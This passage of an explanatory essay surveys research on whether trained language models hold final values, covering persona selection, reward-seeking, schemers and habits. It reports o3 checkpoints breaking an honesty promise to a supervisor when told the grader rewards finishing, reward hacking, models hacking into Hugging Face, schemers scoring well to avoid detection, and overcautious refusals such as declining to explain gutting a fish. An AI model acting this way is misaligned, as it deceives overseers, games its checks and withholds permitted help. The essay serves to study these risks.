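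Smaller models show similar side effects. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, used preference tuning to instil fifteen values, one at a time, in eight open models. Instilling one value tended to bring out related values too, and sometimes contrasting ones. Whatever the value, the models used more human-like language and became more validating and flattering towards users. The flattery was an unintended result of training.

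### The Assistant inside the network

If the Assistant is one character among many, a model's internal activity when it plays the Assistant should resemble its activity when it plays other characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this resemblance in the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer 240 questions while playing 275 roles, from editor and jester to ghost and hive. For each role, they averaged the model's activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, into one long list. They then looked for the directions in which these lists differed most.

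In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to professionals, such as consultants and reviewers. The default Assistant was at the professional end. The researchers defined the "Assistant axis" as the average activation for the Assistant minus the average for the other roles. Pushing a model's activations away from the Assistant made it more likely to take on other identities. When Qwen was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, it normally named the company that developed it. When its activations were pushed away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

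Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis predates the Assistant by applying it to two base models, which had not yet been trained as assistants. They gave these models openings such as "My job is to" and steered them towards the Assistant end of the axis. The completions more often described therapists, consultants and other helpful people, and less often people with a religious purpose. The Assistant thus seems to have developed from representations of helpful humans that the models had already learned from text. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar finding for four individual character traits, whose directions are present within the first 0.22 percent of Olmo 3's pretraining and can still steer the finished model. Later training changes how strongly the traits show but does not erase the directions.

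This is good evidence that the Assistant consists largely of human material, but poor evidence that models contain nothing else. Lu and colleagues used another language model to help draw up their roles, so every role has a name that people use, and a drive without a name would not appear on their map. The main directions also account for only 19 to 34 percent of the variation in activations during ordinary chats. Most of the rest probably reflects the topic and grammar of the reply, but it could include other things. Marks and colleagues warn of the same bias, because researchers may more easily recognise what a model reuses from pretraining.

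### Yudkowsky and Soares's reply

Yudkowsky and Soares regard emergent misalignment as mildly good news. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, another page of their supplement, they accept that tuning a model to behave well in one respect may make it behave well in many. They think this could make weak AIs more useful than they had expected, but they doubt it matters much for a superintelligence.

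One reason is that a direction for "goodness" inside a network is probably only a proxy for goodness. It might, for example, put too much weight on social consensus and too little on uncomfortable truths. Yudkowsky and Soares mention Llama 2's refusal, on ethical grounds, to explain how to gut a fish. OpenAI's experiment offers them some support, because rewarding good traits raised the refusal rate in everyday chats from 1.5 to 2.7 percent.

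A superintelligence that pursued a slightly wrong idea of goodness with all its power could be a disaster, and the persona view doesn't rule that out. But prudishness, conformity and flattery are human faults. They would produce alien results only if a more capable AI found options that fit its distorted idea of goodness but that no human would want.

Yudkowsky and Soares's other reason is that a model can understand a value without caring about it. They point to how easily models switch between characters, professing virtue in one conversation and doing the opposite in another, and ask what drives the machinery that selects the character. Marks and colleagues take seriously the possibility that this machinery has aims of its own. They call the extreme version the "shoggoth" view, after a tentacled monster. On this view, the model is an alien agent that only acts the part of the Assistant.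 At the other extreme is the "operating system" view, on which the model runs characters as a computer runs programs and wants nothing itself.

Models do slip out of character. Lu and colleagues found that all three of their models stayed close to the Assistant character while helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it when users talked about emotional troubles or pressed the model about its own nature. Prompts that told a model to play a harmful character succeeded between 65 and 89 percent of the time. But when the models left the Assistant character, they became other characters from human writing, such as an economist from Brazil or a mystic who speaks in poetic prose.

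Marks and colleagues also report that when Claude Opus 4.6, a finished model, was given only the words "Please write me a poem about cats", without the usual dialogue formatting, it continued them as if they were part of a computer file. A hidden agent with its own aims could presumably have used the opportunity to pursue them.

Another of their tests is harder to explain. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user was about to flip a coin. Heads meant the model would get a dice problem, and tails meant it would have to write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The model had to continue the *user's* words, and it made the coin land heads 88 percent of the time and tails 1 percent. Over many such pairs of tasks, the base model gave each outcome a chance of around 50 percent. Later training had evidently given the model a preference that affected text outside the Assistant's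 lines. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may carry over into everything the model writes, or that the model itself may have come to share them. Either way, most people would share this preference.

### What more reinforcement learning might do

Reinforcement learning can produce capable agents with no human character. Networks that started from random numbers have learned to play chess and Go better than any human, without seeing any human games. Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect language models to turn out differently. First, later training may teach them little that is fundamentally new. Second, a model that can already simulate people pursuing goals can use that ability to pursue goals itself, and it should be easier for training to adapt it than to replace it. They compare this to evolution, which produced wings and flippers by modifying the same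 forelimb.

Marks and colleagues acknowledge that their first reason weakens as developers do more reinforcement learning. They add that later training grew substantially in 2025 and that, in their experience, the persona selection model predicted behaviour no worse than before. They work closely with the models, but this is an impression rather than a measurement.

Measurements of how training affects a model's response to personas are hard to interpret. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) compared models trained in different ways and found that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers made them less sensitive to instructions to adopt a persona, while fine-tuning on example answers left them more sensitive. The lower sensitivity could mean that characters matter less after such reinforcement learning, or that one character has become harder to replace. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize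 in Language Models?* (2026) found no single trend, since training can make a model more responsive to personas overall but less responsive to a particular attribute.

OpenAI's experiment fits the idea that a model's character becomes fixed. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice, then used a test of general misalignment to measure how far the damage spread. A model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning lost 0.36 points, while the model rewarded for good traits lost only 0.08. Because the first model had no reinforcement learning, the researchers can't say whether the good traits protected the second model or whether any long run of reinforcement learning would have. If any long run would have, more reinforcement learning could preserve whatever character a model has when that training starts, including its odd traits.

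Training may distort the character. A commenter on the persona selection model quotes *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which an AI at first gathers information and resources to be a better assistant. Working out this reason each time uses computation, so training gradually removes that step, and the AI ends up wanting those things for their own sake. Its successor aims, among other things, to use computing power and other scarce resources economically. This aim is very similar to the taste for memory-efficient code, and it grows out of a helpful persona. Marks and colleagues ask whether such goals belong to the Assistant or to the model behind it. The commenter answers that they belong to the Assistant, but that the distinction is breaking down by then. The forelimb comparison also allows for this much change, since a flipper is still a forelimb even though it looks very little like a hand.

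*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* reaches a similar conclusion, though it grants that the persona account is roughly true today. No text describes how a kind superintelligence actually behaves, so a model that becomes one must extrapolate from the characters it knows. Its character would develop through solving vast numbers of programming and maths problems, which is nothing like how a person matures, so it would probably differ from anything a human would grow into. One reader replies that training needn't cause a sudden break, and that the motives and quirks it has reinforced all along will mostly persist. Both could be right, because a persona might change slowly and still end up very different from any human's.

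Marks and colleagues describe another way a model could end up with a preference outside the human range, intermediate between the shoggoth and operating system views. A model might develop a simple mechanism, a "router", that chooses which character to play. If training rewarded keeping users engaged, the router could learn to switch to whichever character held the user's attention, even if none of the characters cared about engagement. Similarly, a router could pick whichever programmer character wrote the leanest code. Such a mechanism would be crude, and its goal would probably be easy to guess from the training.

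### Leftovers with a human face

On the persona view, a leftover preference should resemble one that a human, or a character in human writing, might have, such as a dislike of tedious work or a fondness for goblins. The view also suggests an easier way for a model to acquire a final value. Some programmers love economical code for its own sake. A model that takes on the character of such a programmer acquires that value too, without having to develop it from a habit.

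If the persona account is right, how developers impose a memory limit should matter a great deal. Any competent programmer would respect a limit stated in the prompt, so doing so is no evidence of the Assistant's tastes. But if the limit is hidden and the grader fails wasteful programs, low memory use becomes evidence about the Assistant's character. The model might drift towards a particular type of person, perhaps an engineer who learned to program on machines with little memory. It should then acquire some of that engineer's other traits, such as terse comments and a contempt for bloated software. A preference for low memory use without any other such traits would count against the persona account.

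However, human text also includes some very strange characters. Marks and colleagues began a reply for Claude Opus 4 with "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". They find it extremely implausible that anything in its later training encouraged this goal. Paperclips are the stock example in stories about AI takeover, which is presumably where the model got them. An odd final value can therefore come from human text if somebody has written about it. Yudkowsky and Soares have now written about an AI that loves symmetry and elegant memory use, so a future model that expresses those tastes may only be repeating its training text.

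## The case that training favours seeking reward over narrow tastes

A taste for low memory use raises a model's score only on tasks where saving memory helps it succeed. It helps in a programming contest with a tight memory limit. It does nothing for a model summarising a contract, and it hurts when the fastest program needs a large table of stored results. A model that works out what the grader rewards, and does it, can score well on all three tasks. So if developers train a model on enough kinds of task, reinforcement learning should strengthen this general strategy more than any one taste.

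This argument challenges both views discussed so far. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a collection of drives aimed at proxies, but most proxies would stop earning reward as training became more varied. Proponents of the persona view expect the Assistant's character to explain most of what a model does, but a grader may reward things that a helpful and honest Assistant wouldn't do.

People often confuse reward-seeking with reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the developers didn't intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives an example of each without the other. A program playing a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points. It was hacking its reward, but it couldn't have been seeking reward because it had no concept of reward. Another model might consider writing the expected test answers straight into its program, then decide against it because a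 grader would probably notice. That model is seeking reward, yet it behaves exactly as its developers want. Good behaviour is therefore no evidence against reward-seeking, and researchers need a special kind of experiment to detect it.

### What can score well in training

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* puts the argument in terms of cause and effect. A motive leads to actions, the actions lead to reward, and the reward leads training to strengthen the motive, giving it more influence on the finished model. Mallen and Shlegeris give the example of a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a second model that judges its work. An agent that wants only to pass the correct tests would get less reward than one that also passes the tests containing mistakes and impresses the judge.

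They describe three kinds of system that could, in principle, score as well as possible. One kind, "fitness-seekers", wants reward itself or something close to it in the chain of causes, such as influence over how the finished model behaves. Seeking reward and seeking influence can conflict. Suppose developers credibly offer a high reward for doing something harmful, to see whether the model accepts. A reward-seeker accepts, even if it knows that the developers will then try to remove the tendency, while a model that wants influence refuses so that it isn't detected.

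"Schemers" want something further along the chain. A system that wants as many paperclips as possible in the long run needs influence to get them, so it has a reason to score well in training regardless of what it thinks of the tasks. The remaining possibility is a "kludge", a mixture of narrower motives that happen to produce a high reward together. One motive might deal with tests and another with the judge, and some might be rules of conduct or fixed routines.

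Leftover preferences mostly belong among the kludges. Training might build a kludge partly from a liking for economical code, as long as economy is rewarded in some contexts. But a schemer could also have economical code as its goal. A system that cared about memory-efficient code everywhere, far into the future, would have the same reason to score well as one that cared about paperclips. We could then infer little about its goal from the fact that training selected it, since almost any long-term goal would do. This is the case closest to what Yudkowsky and Soares fear. A reward-seeker might save memory by habit, because working out the grader's wishes from scratch each time is slow. It would seem to have a taste for economical code until somebody changed its beliefs about the grader.

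Mallen and Shlegeris doubt that training will favour kludges of narrow tastes, mainly because these do badly on unfamiliar tasks. A model may still know what would earn a high score on such a task, and if it acts on that knowledge, training strengthens the general motive of seeking reward. They compare this to how language models learn to predict text. Training on a passage teaches a model a little about that passage and a little about language in general, and the general lessons accumulate because they apply to other passages too.

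They also describe how the argument could fail. Developers may use only a handful of different graders, in which case one motive for each would be enough. Training also stops before the model's behaviour is the best possible, and many models probably finish reinforcement learning without attempting some tricks that would have raised their scores. So a motive's score matters, but so does how readily training reaches it, the quantity w(D) in the earlier formula. Narrow motives have some advantages here, because they are fast and pretraining on human text supplies a great many of them.

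### How selection adds up

Arguments of this kind have mostly been qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for quantifying the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers verified it on a range of models and training set-ups. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

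A simpler equation shows where such a prediction could come from. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents the training of a language model, treats behaviours rather like competing variants in a population. Let p be the share of attempts in which a behaviour appears, and L its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Let g be the number of standard deviations by which attempts with the behaviour outscore the alternatives. Then

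change in L per batch = κη × g,

where κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. If κη × g is 0.01 and stays there, the odds of the behaviour rise by about 1 percent with every batch. A behaviour that starts in 1 percent of attempts reaches half of them after about 460 batches. One that starts a hundred times rarer needs about 920, only twice as many. Rarity at the start is therefore a weaker protection than it seems.

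The Beam team fitted the constant to a single run and used the corresponding equation for reward to predict how much each part of the reward would rise in 318 runs. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79. Using only measurements from before reinforcement learning began, they could also predict whether a given reward function would spread or suppress a bad habit. They then changed their rewards and filters to remove some of these habits, including rigid templates and needless formatting. These results are encouraging for anyone worried about odd leftovers from training, though the method works only for habits that someone has thought to measure.

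The equation concerns behaviours, and two motives that lead to the same behaviour gain equally when it is rewarded. Variety in the training tasks might still favour one motive over another. Suppose a model has a different narrow taste suited to each kind of task, and at the start of training it acts on the suitable taste 1,000 times as often as it reasons about the grader. Each batch that rewards a motive increases that motive's weight by 1 percent (all these numbers are invented). After 1,000 batches on a single kind of task, both motives have grown equally and the taste is still ahead by 1,000 to 1. If the same 1,000 batches are split evenly among ten kinds of task, each taste gains from only 100 batches and grows 2.7-fold. Reasoning about the grader gains from all 1,000 and grows about 21,000-fold, so it ends up nearly eight times as common as the suitable taste.

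*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, gives a similar result. The less likely reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before it becomes the outcome. On a log-log plot of these two quantities, the boundary between the two outcomes is nearly a straight line.

This argument depends on learning carrying over from one kind of task to another, as one comment on *Physics of RL* points out. If reasoning about the grader in maths doesn't encourage it in programming, then in the example above it grows only 2.7-fold on each kind of task, and the tastes keep their thousandfold lead. The same comment suggests another advantage for reward-seeking. A model that thinks explicitly about reward may find better ways to get it, and so improve faster even if it starts out badly.

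Real training also doesn't mix all its tasks evenly, since developers often alternate between different graders and rounds of fine-tuning. According to *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds*, the system may become a generalist, but it may also learn a separate policy for each environment or keep replacing one strategy with another. The result depends on how easily the system can tell the environments apart and how strongly training pushes it to reuse the same circuits. Programming contests are easy to recognise, so a model could learn to be frugal there and nowhere else, however varied the rest of its training was.

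Reward can't strengthen a motive that the model never acts on, as *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out. A model whose pretraining gave it a conscientious character might solve its tasks honestly from the start and seldom think about graders. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates how this early advantage can grow, because the motives a model already acts on are the ones that get rewarded. The persona view and the reward-seeking view are therefore partly claims about different stages of the same competition between motives, and the arithmetic alone can't show which motive will prevail in a real model.

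### Opposite beliefs about the grader

The best direct evidence comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. A model whose goal is to do what its developers intend and one whose goal is a high score behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell them apart, the researchers changed what models believed about the grader.

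Researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set might describe a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that values honesty, while the other would swap these preferences. Both copies then attempted the same task. If a model doesn't care what the grader rewards, the copies should behave alike or follow the leadership's preferences. The more closely each copy follows the grader described in its documents, the more reward-seeking the original model was.

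Stating the grader's wishes in the prompt might not have worked, because some of the beliefs the researchers wanted to instil were implausible, such as that OpenAI's leadership insists on a particular way of writing loops. A model that read such a claim in a prompt might disbelieve it or suspect a test. In one of the researchers' examples, GPT-5.5 treated an open conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user, presumably because that looked like the right answer.

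They applied the method to copies of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one coding task, the model had explicitly promised its supervisor that it would be honest, and it could finish the task only by breaking that promise.

| Copy of o3 | Breaks the promise when it believes the grader rewards finishing | Breaks it when it believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
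|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model broke its promise about as often after reading that the grader rewards finishing as it had before reading any of the documents. It broke its promise less often after reading that the grader rewards honesty, so its honesty seems to have depended on the supposed reward. After reading either set of documents, the early model broke its promise much less often than it had originally. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty had made honesty more prominent in general.

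They also tested style choices with no moral content, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models sided with the grader more as the run went on, though the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. Reinforcement learning had probably increased the models' interest in graders specifically, rather than just making later models better at absorbing the documents, because the gap stayed flat or changed comparatively little when the documents set two authorities other than the grader against each other.

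Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to hack its rewards. Its behaviour shifted towards the supposed grader by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

These large effects count against the idea that reinforcement learning produces only blind habits, because a habit of breaking promises shouldn't disappear when the model reads about what a grader prefers. The results are weaker evidence about the models people use, which have usually also gone through safety training. Højmark and colleagues doubt that such training would reliably solve the problem, because a competent reward-seeker would work out what the safety graders want and do it.

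### A null result on Olmo 3

In December 2026, a participant in ARENA, a training course for AI safety researchers, tried the method on Olmo 3. The model's developers have released copies from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The effect did not appear (vigji, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026).

Several differences between the models could explain this. Olmo 3 probably had far less reinforcement learning than o3, since its makers spent only about nine days on all the stages after pretraining. Its training may also have been less varied, and if the selection argument is right, variety matters as much as quantity, but OpenAI hasn't published what o3 was trained on. Finally, Olmo 3 may not be capable enough for the test. To show the effect, a model must connect a document about a grader's preferences with a programming task that doesn't mention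 them, and a weaker model might fail to do so whatever its motives.

The order of training stages might matter too. Olmo 3 went through fine-tuning and preference tuning before reinforcement learning. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* measured how often the model's output mentioned that it might be undergoing a test. Such remarks almost never appeared in pretraining. Fine-tuning made them much more common, preference tuning sharply reduced them, and reinforcement learning brought them back. If preference tuning also suppressed reasoning about graders, the later reinforcement learning would have had little of it to strengthen.

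The same work found that about three more weeks of reinforcement learning, with the same data, roughly doubled the rate of these remarks. A model has to notice graders before it can act on their wishes, though it can notice a test without caring about the score. Olmo 3 may have been at an early point on the path that o3 followed, or on a different path. An experimenter could find out by giving an open model a much longer and more varied training run and repeating the test along the way. For now, vigji's result shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce measurable reward-seeking, but it doesn't overturn the o3 findings.

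### Tastes alongside reward-seeking

Even a strong reward-seeker could keep a taste for low memory use. If two programs would earn the same score but one uses less memory, the desire for reward gives the model no reason to prefer either, so even a slight taste for low memory use can decide which one it writes. Varied training would do little to remove such a taste.

Højmark and colleagues' method could help to separate reward-seeking from narrow tastes. Suppose one copy of a model believes that graders reward low memory use, and another believes that they reward high memory use. If the first writes memory-saving programs 75 percent of the time and the second 60 percent, beliefs about the grader explain only the 15-point difference. Something other than reward-seeking must explain why the second copy saves memory so often when it expects to be rewarded for the opposite. It might be a habit,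 the character of a thrifty programmer or a real preference for saving memory.

Models may also seek reward only in some settings. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of tasks. A model might rely on a rough sense of what pleases users in ordinary chat, and reason about graders only in coding tasks that resemble its training. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, argues that models which follow automated graders exactly may do so less when they think a human is judging them. On this view, reward-seeking is one part of a kludge. It guides the model when there are signs of a grader, and other motives guide it elsewhere.

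Mallen and Shlegeris describe a process that could turn a means into an end. Suppose a schemer pursues reward only to protect some distant goal. If it never has to do anything in training except pursue reward, the machinery for its original goal goes unused and may degrade, leaving a system that pursues reward for its own sake. Saving memory might also become an end, as in the *AI 2027* scenario, if a reward-seeker met a memory limit in every task. Varied training makes this less likely, because saving memory would not increase reward on many tasks. It would preserve only the means that help earn reward on almost every task, such as finishing the task or satisfying whoever is judging. If ends form in this way, they should be broad and fairly easy to guess.

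### When no grader is left

Reward-seeking could itself be a value left over from training. Once training ends, no grader changes the model's parameters, but the model may still care how a grader would score it, much as a person might still want top marks years after leaving school. Yudkowsky and Soares could reasonably count this as support for their general argument, since reward is a proxy for what the developers wanted. But anyone who knew that the model had trained with graders could have predicted this value, while that knowledge would not have helped them predict a taste for an unfamiliar kind of symmetry.

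It also isn't clear that any model wants reward as a final value. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or pursues it to protect something else, for instance by avoiding modification. Their experiment can't distinguish between these motives. In one transcript, o3 describes graders as its highest priority, above the user's instructions, but the researchers selected that transcript as a striking example.

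It is also uncertain what a reward-seeker would do without a grader, because its aim would no longer refer to anything definite. It might imagine a grader and try to please that, which is why Meinke sometimes prefers the terms "score-seeking" and "grader-sycophancy". It might fall back on its habits or on the Assistant's character. Mallen and Shlegeris think fitness-seekers are somewhat likely to go on following whatever pressures they meet in deployment, which would make them easier to control than schemers. Puria describes a less comfortable possibility, in which developers remove general knowledge about graders from a model in the hope of making it care less about scores, but training still rewards following instructions to the letter. The model could then learn this as a broad tendency and apply it to people as well, because it would lack the concept of a grader that had limited the tendency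 to graders.

Meinke believes that models now seek reward quite generally and that this already explains some of their worst behaviour outside training. His example is an incident in which models hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He argues that training had surely never rewarded that particular act, so the models must have derived it from the pursuit of a high score. This inference is plausible but uncertain, because models with a strong drive to finish the task by any means would behave in much the same way, even if they never considered a grader. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would have to change the models' beliefs about how the task was graded and see whether they still broke in.

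Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, is more guarded. Its *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current systems' misbehaviour as still "somewhat incoherent", though increasingly similar to fitness-seeking. Its *Fitness-Seekers* gives reward-seeking no special place among the motives that score well, and describes the boundaries between those motives as blurry in practice. A real model might want some mixture of high scores, approval and finished tasks without having settled which it would choose if they conflicted.

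More capable systems might decide what to pursue by reflecting on their aims. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the model leaves out how reflection and deliberation affect what an AI wants. A system that noticed it was seeking the approval of a grader that no longer existed could give up that aim, keep it, or decide that it had really meant something else all along. Selection in training would not have prepared it for any of these responses, because there was always a grader during training.

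## The case that models have habits and no final values

The views so far all assume that a trained model ends up wanting something, whether memory-efficient code, whatever a kindly programmer would want, or a high score. A sceptic can reply that training may leave a model with only a vast number of learned responses to particular contexts, which together produce all of its behaviour. In that case, it would be a mistake to ask which of the model's tendencies are final values, because none of them would be.

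### What reward strengthens

This view grew out of Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target*, which disputed the common assumption in 2022 that a system trained with rewards will come to want reward. Turner argued that a reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it. When you eat pizza with your friends, for example, the taste triggers a reward signal in your brain, which strengthens thoughts such as that the shop is nearby, that the evening will be fun, and that you pay at the till. If you weren't thinking about reward, the signal doesn't strengthen any thoughts about reward.

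The same goes for a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations running at the time, which mostly concern trash. Even if the walls were blue at every press, nobody would expect the robot to seek out blue walls, and Turner saw no better reason to expect it to seek out button presses. Training selects for high reward, but it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, so this selection doesn't show that the robot would seek out the presses.

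Turner conceded in 2025 that language models are a harder case for his argument. A model that has read about graders in pretraining can think about them from the start of reinforcement learning, and training may then strengthen those thoughts, as the results on o3 suggest it did. The writer Gwern raised a broader objection, recorded in the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*. He argued that reward is the target for a wide range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner's argument was mainly about methods that adjust a network's behaviour directly, with no built-in planner searching for reward, but developers mostly use such methods on language models.

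Turner does expect trained systems to have values. He thinks the trash robot would come to want trash put away, and would avoid pressing the button because doing so would train it to care about something else. Sceptics about final values accept his account of training but don't conclude that the robot would have such values. They argue that strengthening its routine for grabbing trash isn't enough to make it care how much trash there is in the world.

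### Describing a model without mentioning ends

Betley offers a practical reason to talk about "cognitive patterns" instead of wants. Good science often needs the right concepts first, and the present vocabulary for language models may be holding alignment research back. Terms that reflect how training works might do better. Betley judges such terms by whether they help people understand, predict and align models, so the proposal doesn't depend on proving that models lack values.

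The definition that Betley takes from Mallen and Shlegeris also makes a pattern's influence measurable, at least in principle. The influence is how differently the model would have acted without the pattern. Suppose a model writes memory-efficient programs for 80 percent of contest problems. A researcher disables a pattern that responds to a stated memory limit, and the figure drops to 30 percent, but the model's web pages don't change. The pattern then has a large influence on contest programs and none on web pages. With a full list of such patterns, one could predict what the model would write in any setting, and adding that it "wants" memory-efficient code would not improve the prediction.

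A sceptic can also accept that models plan. A model that spends hours fixing a program is clearly choosing actions for their results, but its goal came from the user's prompt, and a different prompt would have given it a different goal. It could be good at pursuing whatever goal it is given without having any of its own. Evidence that models are getting better at long tasks therefore doesn't show that they have final values.

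The weak point of this vocabulary is that nobody knows what counts as one pattern. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) started from a Darwinian picture in which circuits inside a network compete to survive training, but came to think that this picture takes for granted the confusing part, which is what counts as a circuit. Its predictions vary greatly depending on the definition. The essay tentatively suggests looking for the parts of a network that training selects together.

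A broad enough pattern is hard to tell from a value, which matters for the sceptic's case. For example, "In any context, favour the plan that uses less memory" is a computation that influences actions, so it meets the definition. The habits-only view is therefore substantial only if it includes the testable claim that the patterns are narrow and that none of them ranks outcomes across unrelated contexts.

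### The hot mess

If models have no stable ends, their mistakes should look haphazard. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how haphazard they are. The researchers, several of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, gave the same model the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into a consistent part and an inconsistent part:

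error = bias² + variance.

"Error-incoherence" is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes have no common direction.

Suppose, for example, that the ideal program for some task uses 100 megabytes of memory. One model's four attempts all use 60. Its bias is 40, so its squared error is 1,600, all of it from bias. Another model's attempts use 60, 140, 60 and 140 megabytes. Its squared error is also 1,600, but all of it is variance, because the attempts average exactly 100. A third model's attempts use 40, 80, 40 and 80. Its bias² is 1,600 and its variance is 400, so its error-incoherence is 0.2. Only the first and third models show any sign of a tendency to save memory.

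Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models of several sizes on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser moving step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function.

| What changed | Effect on error-incoherence |
|---|---|
| Longer reasoning or more actions, comparing different questions | Rose in every setting |
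| Longer reasoning or more actions on the same question | Rose, though accuracy hardly differed |
| Larger Qwen3 models on easy questions | Fell |
| Larger Qwen3 models on the hardest questions | Stayed level or rose, with a noisy trend |
| Larger networks imitating an optimiser | Rose |
| A larger reasoning budget | Fell slightly for most models |
| Averaging several answers | Fell |

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AIs' failures at complex tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

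The results count against the view that models become consistent maximisers as they grow. They are weaker evidence that models have no goals, because a system can have a goal and still pursue it erratically. As the networks that imitated an optimiser grew, their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers take this to mean that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

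The study also could not have detected this kind of taste. On the programming tasks, it measured error by failed tests, so a program that passed every test while saving memory nobody needed would have an error of zero. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear right answers, where they think the training objective largely matched what its designers intended. They worry that the consistent part of the error would dominate if the objective were badly specified. Other researchers measured models' choices directly and found that larger models chose more consistently.

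A small consistent error can also do harm even when random errors are much larger. Suppose a model makes 10,000 separate decisions and in each one saves 1 megabyte too many on average, with random variation of about 10 megabytes either way. The consistent error is too small to notice in any single decision, but it adds up to about 10,000 megabytes, while the random errors largely cancel out and leave a total of around 1,000. Random errors don't always cancel, however. In a long chain of irreversible actions, one early mistake can throw off everything after it, which is one reason Hägele and colleagues expect long tasks to go wrong incoherently.

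### How a means could become an end

The main reply to the sceptic is that habits can become final values. A model trained under a tight memory limit may at first reason, on every problem, that the obvious program would exceed the limit and fail the tests, so it needs a leaner one. As in the *AI 2027* scenario, training could remove these steps, which use extra compute, and keep only their conclusion, a stored judgement that leaner programs are better.

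Let c be the cost of working the answer out, e the share of problems on which the stored judgement is wrong, and L the score lost when it is wrong. Ignoring mistakes in the reasoning itself, the stored judgement does better whenever

e × L < c.

Suppose a model loses 0.02 points for working out the right choice and 0.5 points for making a wrong one. Relying on a stored judgement then scores better if that judgement is wrong on fewer than 4 percent of problems. While the limit is tight, it might be wrong on 1 percent, an average loss of 0.005 points, so training strengthens it. If developers lift the limit, it might be wrong on 30 percent, an average loss of 0.15 points, so further training on such problems would favour working out the choice again. Without that training, the stored judgement stays, because it contains no record of the reason that once justified it.

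In *Value systematization* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo writes that people with a single overarching value don't calculate everything from first principles. Utilitarians, for example, usually "cache" instrumental goals such as keeping promises, and pursue them by default. The effort of working out that promises are useful is then spread over many decisions.

Whether training leaves a model with a habit or a final value depends on what the model stored. If it stored an action, such as reusing an old array instead of creating a new one, it has a habit in the sceptic's sense, and that habit gives it no way to save memory in a language that doesn't allow such reuse. If it stored an evaluation, such as scoring plans partly by their memory use, it will look for new ways to save memory when it plans, including ways that training never rewarded. This is very close, at least in behaviour,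 to valuing low memory use for its own sake.

Training on long and varied problems should favour models that store a standard for comparing plans, because planning requires one and tricks learned on particular problems carry over badly to new ones. A sceptic can answer that the prompt supplies the standard each time. Probably both happen, since a prompt that asks for a working program leaves many choices open, and the model has to make them by some standard of its own.

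*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves for a simple case that even a slight confusion of means and ends can do a lot of damage. It is about AI systems that learn people's goals by watching their choices. For example, Alice might pick vegetables over ice cream because she loves vegetables, or because she wants to be healthy even though she dislikes them. If she dislikes them but the system concludes that she loves them, it will cook her more vegetables when it should be looking for healthier ice cream.

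Their model has three states: an ordinary one, a means and an end. The system leaves the ordinary state only about once in 100 steps. It then passes through the means, where it loses 1 point, and reaches the end, where it gains 100, before returning to the ordinary state. This loop earns 99 points about every 102 steps, or just under 1 point a step. If the system mistakenly values the means at 5 points instead, it will choose to stay there forever. Under that valuation, staying earns 5 points a step, while the loop still earns only about 1. In fact, the system loses 1 point at every step, the worst score possible.

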